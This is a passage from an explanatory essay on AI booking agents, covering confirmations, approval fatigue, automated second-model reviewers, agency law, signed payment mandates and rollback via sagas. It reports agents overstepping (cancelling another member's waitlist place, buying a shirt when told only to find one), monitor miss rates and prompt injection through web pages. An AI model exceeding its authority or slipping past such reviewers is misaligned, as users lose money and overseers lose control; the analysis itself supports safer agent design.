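For small uncertainties, the agent can also guess and tell the user what it chose. "I chose an aisle seat, which you can change free of charge until check-in" takes a few seconds to read and needs no reply, and the traveller can correct the guess if it was wrong. This works because changing the seat is free. It wouldn't work for the non-refundable ticket, because the traveller would get the message after the money had been spent.

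## Does approval before the final step protect the user?

A confirmation comes later than a clarifying question. The agent has a particular action ready, such as paying for a flight, and asks the user's permission to take it. The user can still correct a mistake at no cost at that point, as long as the agent asks and the user reads what it shows them.

### How a confirmation works

Either the model or the harness has to recognise that an action needs approval. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, relied heavily on the model. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes its instructions from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. They required the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.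 According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company based its policy on how much an action could harm the user or anyone else and how easy it would be to reverse.

A model can fail to ask for approval, so it is safer for software to withhold the means of payment until the user agrees. OpenAI's newer payment service does this, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code, so the agent never receives the real card number.

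The user also needs enough information to decide. This would be a poor confirmation for the Lisbon flight:

> I've found a great flight to Lisbon that fits your budget. Shall I book it?

The traveller can't check anything in it. A good confirmation might read:

> **Pay $850 for this flight? The airline won't refund or change this ticket.**
>
> Out: leaves Boston Tuesday 11 May, 20:00; lands in Lisbon Wednesday 12 May, 07:40
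>
> Back: leaves Lisbon Saturday 15 May, 15:30; lands in Boston the same day, 18:10
>
> Passenger: name exactly as on your passport. Extras: none. Card ending 4021.
>
> I chose Tuesday because a Wednesday flight would land on Thursday, after your conference opens. With the $530 hotel room, the trip comes to $1,380. A changeable ticket would bring it to $1,530, which is over your limit.
>
> Approve / Change something / Don't book

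This message includes the landing dates, so the traveller could tell if the agent had misread the request. It also includes a note that the agent departed from the literal wording. The price and the refund rule come first because the traveller may not read to the end.

The details the traveller approves should come from the airline's checkout page, not the agent's memory. If the agent meant to choose 11 May but clicked on 11 June, a summary written from memory would show 11 May, and the traveller would approve the wrong ticket.

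The approval should cover only this ticket on these terms. The harness can store the approved flights, passenger, price and refund rule, then compare them with the checkout page just before it pays. If the fare has risen to $870 or the airline has removed the baggage allowance, the agent has to ask again. To avoid waking the traveller over a few dollars, the agent could initially request approval for "up to $870". The $1,500 budget should not replace that approval, because it would let the fare rise by $120 without the traveller knowing. The approval should also expire, since someone who agreed on Monday may have made other arrangements by Thursday.

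### What OpenAI measured in Operator

Operator's system card contains an early public measurement of how much confirmations might help. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. OpenAI judged that eight could be easily reversed within a few minutes and that the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. The right-hand column below lists what a confirmation may have needed to show for the user to catch each one.

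| Serious error | What the user would need to see |
|---|---|
| An email to the wrong recipient | The full address |
| Labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk (two cases) | Which labels, and from how many emails |
| A medication reminder with the wrong date | The date and the day of the week |
| The wrong item in a food delivery order | The item as it appears in the restaurant's basket |

With only 100 prompts, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Price is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. The reminder cost nothing, but it could have led someone to miss their medicine.

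OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI also reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this figure.

Those two figures are consistent only if users catch almost every error they are asked to review. Suppose the agent asks before 92% of risky actions and the user catches a share h of the errors in those it asks about. Confirmations then prevent 0.92 × h of the errors, so h would have to be about 98% to prevent 90%. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the model asked unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on this test, even though it would be impractical to use.

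The system card's sample confirmations also give fairly little detail. In one, the agent has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them, without telling the user how many there are or whether they could be recovered. The user could look at the browser, though.

Operator had other protections against mistakes. It refused some tasks, such as bank transactions. It also had a watch mode for sites such as email services, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This gave users a chance to notice errors that no confirmation covered, but they couldn't leave the agent to work on its own there. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it kept the same general approach and trained the model further on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse.

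### Approval policies in late 2026

Always-on agents can't depend on a user watching the screen, so companies now divide the checking between people and software. People mostly still approve purchases, as they do with Muse. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI also promises a security check for each purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to agents, within limits the users set in advance.

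Policies for other actions vary more. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Agents that businesses build with OpenAI's tools need a person's approval by default for actions that can change data, but the agent's creator can change that setting, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

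Anthropic relies more on software. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for several plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. An automated check reviews the agent's actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another approach when an action is blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the company would extend this default in late October to new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

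### Approving by habit

Anthropic made the change partly because users approved nearly everything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the August announcement reports 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, often called approval fatigue. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal.

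An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Fatigue made them less careful, but they approved about five in six of these commands even when fresh. Fewer requests would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

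The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the results to support its new default. Most people can also judge a price more easily than a computer command, so users might do much better with bookings. But if Operator's users had been no more attentive than these testers, its confirmations would have prevented about one error in eight instead of nine in ten.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may find it easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a single command. But a rejection doesn't mean the user found an error, and most people in the earlier study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans.

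Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where frustrated users of the programming agent Codex switched to a mode without enforced limits.

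Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In its study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from people adjusting a default that asks about every action.

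Stepping in to correct an agent works for programming because the programmer can often reverse a bad edit. It works less well for booking a flight, where the agent may go from the last form to a completed payment in seconds.

### Asking less often

The ask-or-act rule needs a small change for confirmations, because the user may approve a mistake. If q is the chance that the action is wrong, h the chance that the user notices, L the loss and c the cost of interrupting them, a confirmation is worthwhile when:

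q × h × L > c

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the $850 ticket is wrong and worthless to the traveller, and the time it takes them to read the confirmation is worth $1. If they would notice the error 90% of the time, asking prevents an average loss of $15.30. If they have become as inattentive as the testers late in a session, and would notice it only 5% of the time, asking prevents an average loss of just $0.85, which is less than the $1 of reading time. Each unnecessary request can therefore make the important ones less useful. An agent should save its confirmations for expensive actions and for those that are hard to reverse, even free ones such as sending an email.

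It can also group related actions. The Lisbon agent could ask once about the flight and the room, since they share a budget. If the room then sold out, the agent would have to ask again before buying the flight, because the traveller agreed to the two as a pair. But a $40 seat fee is easier to miss in a total of $1,380 than in a request of its own. Some payment systems may also limit grouping. ChatGPT Wallet requires a check for every purchase, so a flight and a room from different sellers would presumably need two.

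### Letting a second model check

The other way to reduce requests is to have software screen routine actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do limited damage. A second agent reviews the remaining 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases, so only three reach the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would interrupt the user.

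Claude Code similarly lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without review, but sends most other actions to a second model. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. A check like that might have stopped the agent that responded to Bird's question about the waitlist by removing someone.

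Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented, for example because they had approved something similar earlier. In a booking, it might treat a traveller's approval of a $40 seat as approval of a $90 upgrade.

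The second model did much better than people in the experiment with dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Willison agrees that automatic screening is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

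Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

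Screening designed for programming may not suit bookings. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls from its second model, partly so that hidden instructions on a web page can't influence it. But in a booking, the refund rule and any sign that "Continue" will complete the sale are on the web page. The second model needs that information to judge the click, but giving it the page makes it easier to manipulate. Ordinary software could copy the price, dates and refund rule from the checkout page and give the second model only those.

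The agent also has to accept a refusal instead of looking for a way around it. Claude Code goes back to asking the user when its auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots launched with, respects automatic review and warnings.

Anthropic acknowledges that someone who actually checks every action could be worse off with auto mode, and doesn't present it as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. For a non-refundable flight, it makes sense to have software compare the details and still ask the traveller, who may know something that isn't in the request.

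### What approval can't catch

An agent won't ask for approval of an action if it doesn't identify the action as important. The restaurant table that Instinct booked may have cost nothing at the time, because the $200 was due only on cancellation. A safeguard that runs only when the agent makes a payment would miss a booking like that.

Approval before the final step also comes too late to prevent some harm. In the Lisbon run, the agent places a temporary hold on a seat and enters the traveller's passport number before it reaches the payment page. If the traveller then declines the flight, the airline may still have the number. Operator's instruction not to confirm intermediate steps would have avoided many pointless questions, but it could also have let the agent enter the passport number without asking. A booking agent should get separate approval before entering sensitive personal data,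 unless the user has already agreed to give it to that seller.

Users can't object to a harm that the approval request doesn't mention. If Bird's agent had asked, "Shall I move you from fourth to third?", he would have had no reason to refuse. He might well have refused an honest request, such as "Shall I cancel another member's place to move you up?" Some people already pay closer attention when their agent's work affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking Claude's actions himself when they affect other teams.

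A confirmation also shows only the option the agent chose. Suppose the agent mistakenly searched only morning flights for the trip home, and missed a Saturday afternoon flight that cost $120 less. Every detail on the approval screen would be correct, and the traveller would approve it. The agent could make such errors easier to notice by adding a line about how it searched, such as "cheapest of six morning flights home". A traveller who had never asked for a morning flight would then know what to question.

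## How can a user limit what the agent may do?

A user can approve a purchase only if they are there when the agent asks. Suppose the $850 fare to Lisbon has sold out and the cheapest is now $960. The traveller is about to board a ten-hour flight, so they tell the agent to buy a ticket if the price falls below $900. The agent will then be acting on permission given before either of them knew which tickets would be on sale. The traveller could write a list of permissions, but no list covers every case. If an $890 ticket turns up with a six-hour stop in Newark, the agent can't tell from the price limit whether to buy it.

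Shipowners and investors had this problem long before software. They relied on others to act for them out of sight, and courts had to decide which of those acts counted as the owner's own. The rules the courts developed are called agency law, in which an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal.

### What a human agent may do

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarise the American rules, under which an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's textbook chapter *Agency* (2025), extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Somebody who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense.

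The section also covers ambiguous instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means, it should follow that meaning. Otherwise it should read the instructions as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about.

Courts can read authority broadly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange housing and transport. But authority has limits. In one of Open Casebook's examples, an agent hired to buy books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that also gives up the principal's right to a trial over an unrelated matter.

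Three choices in the Lisbon task show how the test works.

The agent may buy the Tuesday flight, although the request mentions only Wednesday to Friday, because it has seen when the conference opens and a reasonable person would infer that the traveller wants to be there for the opening. If the agent knew from earlier trips that this traveller always gives the departure date first, that known meaning would take priority over the inference, and the agent would need to ask the traveller about the conflict.

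At checkout, the airline offers $90 off to anyone who joins its travel club, which costs $60 a year and renews automatically. Joining would save $30 on this trip, but the agent has no authority to sign the traveller up, because the traveller asked only for a flight and a room.

The non-refundable ticket is harder to judge. A changeable one would take the trip over $1,500, so a reasonable agent could conclude that the traveller's budget implies the cheaper fare. If the agent has read an email from the organisers warning that the dates may move, the same conclusion looks careless. A fixed list of permissions can't reproduce the legal test, because what is reasonable depends on what the agent knows, even when the traveller's words are the same.

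Under section 3.09, authority also ends without anybody cancelling it if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the organisers call off the conference, a human agent has to stop looking for flights, even if the traveller is in the air and hasn't heard.

### Where the comparison breaks down

According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), the apparent consensus is that AI agents can't be agents under common law, although some scholars disagree. Kolt uses agency law as a way to analyse the problem, not as law that already applies to these systems.

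*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent, unlike software, consents to the principal's control. The human agent also takes on a duty of loyalty, which rules out things like accepting a secret commission from a hotel. A model takes on no such duty and faces no loss for acting disloyally. Any duty of this kind would have to fall on the company that runs the model, which may have its own reasons to prefer certain hotels.

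The reasonableness test also depends on the agent sharing the principal's everyday knowledge. A human assistant who misjudges what "near the venue" means will inconvenience one employer, but a model that misjudges it can repeat the mistake for every user who makes a similar request.

Limits on an agent protect the traveller better if the seller can see them too. In agency law, a principal (here the traveller) can be bound by an agent's unauthorised act if the seller reasonably believed, because of something the principal did, that the agent had authority. This is called apparent authority. A seller can question a person who comes to buy something, but when software uses the traveller's login, the seller may see only a valid account.

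### Limits that software can enforce

Agency law gives a good standard for judging an agent's choices, but it doesn't stop bad ones. Technical limits can stop them, because they apply whatever the model outputs.

The user can start by restricting the agent's credentials. Many websites use OAuth, a standard for giving an application an access token instead of the user's password. A token might let the agent read a calendar but not change it. Vogel argues that an assistant should get only the access a task requires, so permission to read an inbox shouldn't become permission to send email. But tokens are usually tied to an account rather than a task, so a token the user approved weeks ago for buying tickets will still work when they ask the agent only to compare prices.

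A spending cap limits the damage from a mistake, as long as it covers total spending and not just each purchase. It doesn't make a mistake less likely, since the wrong ticket may be cheaper than the right one.

A list of permitted sellers keeps the agent away from fraudulent shops, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying a ticket the traveller doesn't want from an honest airline. An expiry date on a permission stops the agent from using it later for a new purpose.

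A user can revoke permission early, but this works only if every system involved acts on the revocation, which Instinct reportedly failed to do. Similarly, in law, a principal's revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but the agent's apparent authority lasts until the seller can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Software that cancels a permission therefore has to notify both the agent and the seller.

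### A mandate for the Lisbon trip

A mandate combines such limits in a recorded statement of what the agent may buy or do, in a form that others can check. The traveller might approve this one before boarding:

> Book one return ticket from Boston to Lisbon, in my name, for up to $900. It must land in Lisbon by 09:00 on Wednesday 12 May and in Boston by 20:00 on Sunday 16 May. Book one private room within 2 km of the venue, from 12 May until the day I fly home, for up to $600. Use only the airlines and hotel sites on my list, and pay only with the card ending 4021. Don't buy insurance, memberships or other paid extras. Give my passport number only to the airline. Don't change or cancel any other bookings, mine or anyone else's. This permission ends on 30 April, when I cancel it, or once you have booked one flight and one room, whichever comes first.

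This is much more careful than the original request, but it would still allow a bad booking. The agent could choose a flight home on Thursday 13 May because it costs $60 less than Saturday's. That flight lands in Boston well before Sunday evening, and a one-night hotel stay fits the rule about dates. But the traveller would miss most of Thursday and all of Friday at the overseas conference they had travelled to attend.

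Adding "leave Lisbon after 18:00 on Friday" would fix that, but the agent could still pick a route with a 35-minute connection. Each new line could also rule out a good option, such as a flight that lands at 09:10. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent stays within the mandate's limits but buys a $380 flight to Denver International when the user meant a regional airport.

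A human agent would have no authority to book the Thursday flight, because anyone who knew about the conference would see that it defeats the purpose of the trip. A company that counted every purchase within the mandate as correct would count this booking as correct too. The mandate works best as an outer limit, and the agent should still try to do what the traveller wants within it.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

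Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets sellers and payment companies check a mandate themselves. A seller can't use a mandate stored only in the agent's own software to decide whether to accept an order. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported AP2's launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Two working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing the work.

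AP2 relies on digital signatures. Someone signs a document with a secret key, and others use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Version 0.2 of its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

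When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a statement of its contents and price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user. This is a screen controlled by ordinary code, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run it.
3. The user confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
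4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the basket, and the payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket. Each returns a signed receipt.

If the user will be away, the agent first has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits instead of a finished basket. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent then finds something that seems to fit, signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key, and presents both sets. The seller can refuse to go ahead until the user returns to approve the basket.

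| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits on the basket and payment |
| Whose key signs the final purchase | The user's | The agent's |
| What the seller checks | That the basket is the one the user approved | That the basket meets the user's limits |

AP2 also guards against duplicate purchases. Once the agent has used an open mandate, it must not use that mandate for another purchase unless it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. If a payment page freezes, the agent must not buy a second ticket to Lisbon until it has that receipt.

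The designers don't trust the agent to follow these rules. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code checks that the agent stays within the signed limits, so a manipulated agent can still make bad choices but can't exceed those limits.

AP2 allows a simpler arrangement in which the agent's provider holds the key and signs on the user's behalf. This is a weakness because, if the user later disputes a purchase with that provider, the main evidence of their consent will be a signature the provider made.

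### How much of the Lisbon mandate AP2 can check

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, payee, card and payment date, among others. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the purchase itself: a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items.

| Part of the Lisbon mandate | Can AP2's standard limits enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Prices, card, sellers and expiry | Yes |
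| No paid extras | Yes, if the seller lists the extra as a separate item |
| Landing times and distance from the venue | Only if the mandate lists every acceptable flight and room |
| Passport number and other bookings | No |

The rule on extras helps against the pre-ticked insurance box. The basket has to match the list of items exactly, so an unlisted insurance policy makes the check fail even if the total is under $900.

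The lack of a limit on landing times is the more serious gap. The traveller could list particular flights, but that would make it much less useful to have the agent search while they are away. Developers may define new kinds of limit, such as a latest landing time, but sellers would then have to support them.

The flight and the hotel have separate caps of $900 and $600 because AP2's standard check on items doesn't let one open checkout mandate cover purchases from two sellers, so each booking needs its own. Fixed caps keep the total within $1,500, but they also prevent the agent from spending $650 on a better room after finding an $800 flight.

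### Verifiable Intent

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a related system it developed with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. It is compatible with AP2 and can also work with other payment protocols.

The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), has up to three layers of signed records:

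| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the card credentials | The user's identity and public key | About a year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final purchase | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | Limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final purchase | About 5 minutes |

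Each layer identifies the key that may sign the next one, so a bank can trace the final payment back to the user. The payment network and the seller each see only the parts they need. The last layer expires quickly, so a thief has little time to misuse a stolen record.

Software enforces limits on the amount and on who receives the money. Descriptions such as a product's name, colour or size only provide context. If a seller treated a flight's landing time as a description, the Wednesday deadline would be recorded but wouldn't prevent the agent from booking a flight that lands later.

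A 30-day mandate can also outlast its purpose. If the organisers cancel the conference in the second week, a human agent's authority ends, but the limits signed for an AI agent remain valid. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes adding conditions about the outside world to Verifiable Intent. Its examples are financial, such as requiring a trading venue to be open at the moment of purchase. A similar condition for travel might require that the conference is still on.

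### Proof of approval and proof of meaning

Fourez asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". A signed record can prove that the traveller approved a $900 limit and that the Thursday ticket cost less. But according to tianpan.co, it can't prove that the purchase matched what the user meant.

Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, made a related criticism in August 2026 in *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (Stuff, reprinted from The Conversation). In the article's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the user's instruction.

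Luitel lists five requirements for settling such a dispute:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a reference that connects the records of every company involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later changes

Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of these, but notes that it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or who bears the loss. The headline of the Fortune reprint, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), goes further and calls the system "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. That is too harsh, because a seller that insisted on an AP2 mandate would refuse the shirt order, since the user never signed one. The protection fails if the seller also accepts an ordinary login with a saved card.

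Google and Mastercard don't appear to have replied publicly. AP2's specification supports part of the criticism, since it leaves out how the agent works out what the user wants. It partly addresses this gap by having the agent repeat the task back before the user leaves. That would help a traveller who noticed that the condition about the flight home was missing, but people often approve flawed plans.

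Luitel suggests that the provider also keep the user's original words with the limits it derived from them. This wouldn't stop the agent from buying the Thursday ticket, but it would let an investigator see that the traveller had asked for a trip to a conference ending on Friday, and that the agent had lost this condition when it drafted the mandate. An investigator who had only the mandate would find nothing wrong with the purchase.

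American lawmakers are considering some of these requirements. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, covers agents whose authority is documented, limited and revocable, and would generally require them to keep real-time records. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the different companies' systems. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working on agent identity, but its draft paper starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

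### Research proposals on delegation

South and colleagues set out an early version of these ideas in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They argue that a website should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The user would create a digital authorisation for the agent, much as people already let a calendar application read their events. An airline could then tell whether it was dealing with the traveller, the traveller's agent or a stranger's bot.

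*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions about who should do a task and with what authority. It also covers agents that pass work on to other agents. The traveller's agent might hand the hotel search to a specialist agent, which then hires a third to phone hotels. At each handover, the parties need to agree on roles, limits and responsibility, and the purpose of the task has to remain clear. Under a comparable rule in agency law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The current version of AP2 does not cover such handovers.

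Both proposals require that the agent's authority be explicit and limited, and that its actions can be traced to whoever is accountable for them. South and colleagues focus on what a website can verify, while Tomašev and colleagues also ask whether the agent is suitable for the task and has understood it. Neither paper measures how well its proposed design works in real bookings.

The requirements that ordinary code can check have had the most testing. Verifiable Intent comes with working code and software tests that can show that a program rejects an invalid signature or a payment over the limit. In experiments by Reddy and colleagues, software gates that checked actions before they happened made agents more successful, though the gates enforced an airline's policy rather than a traveller's mandate.

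Researchers have not tested nearly as thoroughly whether a mandate captures what its user meant. They could ask people to approve mandates for real trips they are planning, let agents choose bookings within the limits, and count how many bookings the travellers reject. The Thursday flight would count as a failure in such a study, even though it would pass every signature check.

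## Can a wrong booking be undone, and who pays if it cannot?

Suppose the agent buys the Thursday flight home, which meets every limit in the mandate, but the traveller wants Saturday's instead. Undoing the purchase could mean restoring everything to how it was before the agent paid. It could also mean compensation, a later action that offsets the purchase, such as cancelling the ticket for a partial refund.

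In research on automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to stop agents from taking risky actions, cites this classical definition. Hardly any booking is reversible in this strict sense. If an agent cancels a hotel room free of charge, the room has still been off the market for a few days, and the hotel still has the guest's name. For a traveller, the useful question is which effects of a booking remain after the best available action to offset it, such as cancelling.

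| Step | Offsetting action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a fare | Release the hold | Another buyer may have gone elsewhere |
| Reserve a cancellable room | Cancel before the deadline | No cost to the traveller, but the hotel may have turned a guest away |
| Buy a changeable ticket | Change it | Any fee, and any rise in the fare |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Usually none once any free cancellation period ends | Most or all of the fare is lost |
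| Send the airline a passport number | Ask the airline to delete it | The airline has seen it and may have to keep a record |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. For bookings, the category has to depend on the fare and the date, because the same tool can buy a flexible ticket or a basic one, and a room that is free to cancel becomes expensive to cancel once the deadline passes.

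### Sagas

Database designers met this problem in the 1980s. A database can normally treat several changes as a single transaction, which either happens completely or leaves no trace. To do this it may lock the records involved, and if the transaction takes hours, everybody else has to wait. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem suggested splitting a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairing each with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If step T_j fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

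T₁, T₂, …, T_{j−1}, C_{j−1}, …, C₂, C₁

The agent should undo steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it has reserved a hotel and then a taxi to the hotel, it should cancel the taxi first.

Garcia-Molina and Salem used an airline example to explain why compensating for a step differs from restoring the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a step adds one, making 81. Two other people then book, making 83. To compensate, the system subtracts one, leaving 82. If it restored the old figure of 80, it would erase those two people's reservations.

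### Sagas for agents

In *GoEX* (2024), Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed letting a language model act first and having the user judge the result. Judging a result is often easier than checking a plan or code beforehand. This is safe only if the user can reverse the action, so their software tried to pair each action with one that undid it. Where that was impossible, it limited the damage an agent could do by restricting its permissions.

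*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents. The system records which steps depend on which, so if a flight reservation fails, it cancels the related hotel and train bookings. Chang and Geng say the task either completes or is compensated back to the original state. That claim is too strong for travel, because if the hotel keeps a $50 fee, the traveller is still $50 short.

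Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the recovery code, choose each compensating action and find the details it needs. A model that invents a reservation number will fail to cancel the reservation. RAC moves most of this work into the harness, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, the harness tries again if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally cancels the logged actions in reverse order. It takes pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" from the tools' own descriptions or from the developer, and asks a language model only if neither supplies one. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model in both time and the amount of text processed.

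If RAC can't find a compensating action, it treats the original action as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. This default would be dangerous for bookings. An airline's tools might offer no way to cancel a non-refundable ticket because the airline won't take it back, and RAC would then skip the purchase that the traveller most needs to hear about. A booking agent should instead assume that the action had side effects, and report any state-changing action that it can't offset.

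Whether an agent should undo every booking when one fails also depends on what the user wants. In Perera and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, so it has to undo the first two bookings. That makes sense for a driving holiday, but the Lisbon traveller would take a taxi, and would be angry if the agent cancelled the conference trip because it couldn't get a car.

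A bigger limitation is that a saga starts to unwind only when something signals a failure. A sold-out car triggers an error message, but the Thursday flight doesn't, because its ticket is valid. RAC can also run developer-written checks for errors of meaning, but if these are based on the same misreading of the request as the agent's, nothing will start the cancellation until the traveller reads the itinerary.

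*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how an agent that restarts after a crash can repeat an irreversible action. The saga engine in *Janus* (2026) writes a record before it acts, so that it can resume from the log after a crash. For a payment, the log would show that the agent was about to pay, but not whether the airline received the money, so the agent must check with the airline before it tries again.

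Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offered a mechanism for rolling back. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM and similar systems let people inspect a rollback only after it has happened. Users could judge a booking better if they saw the cancellation terms before they approved it, for example if the approval screen said "free to cancel until 18:00 on Sunday 9 May, Lisbon time".

### Which booking should come first?

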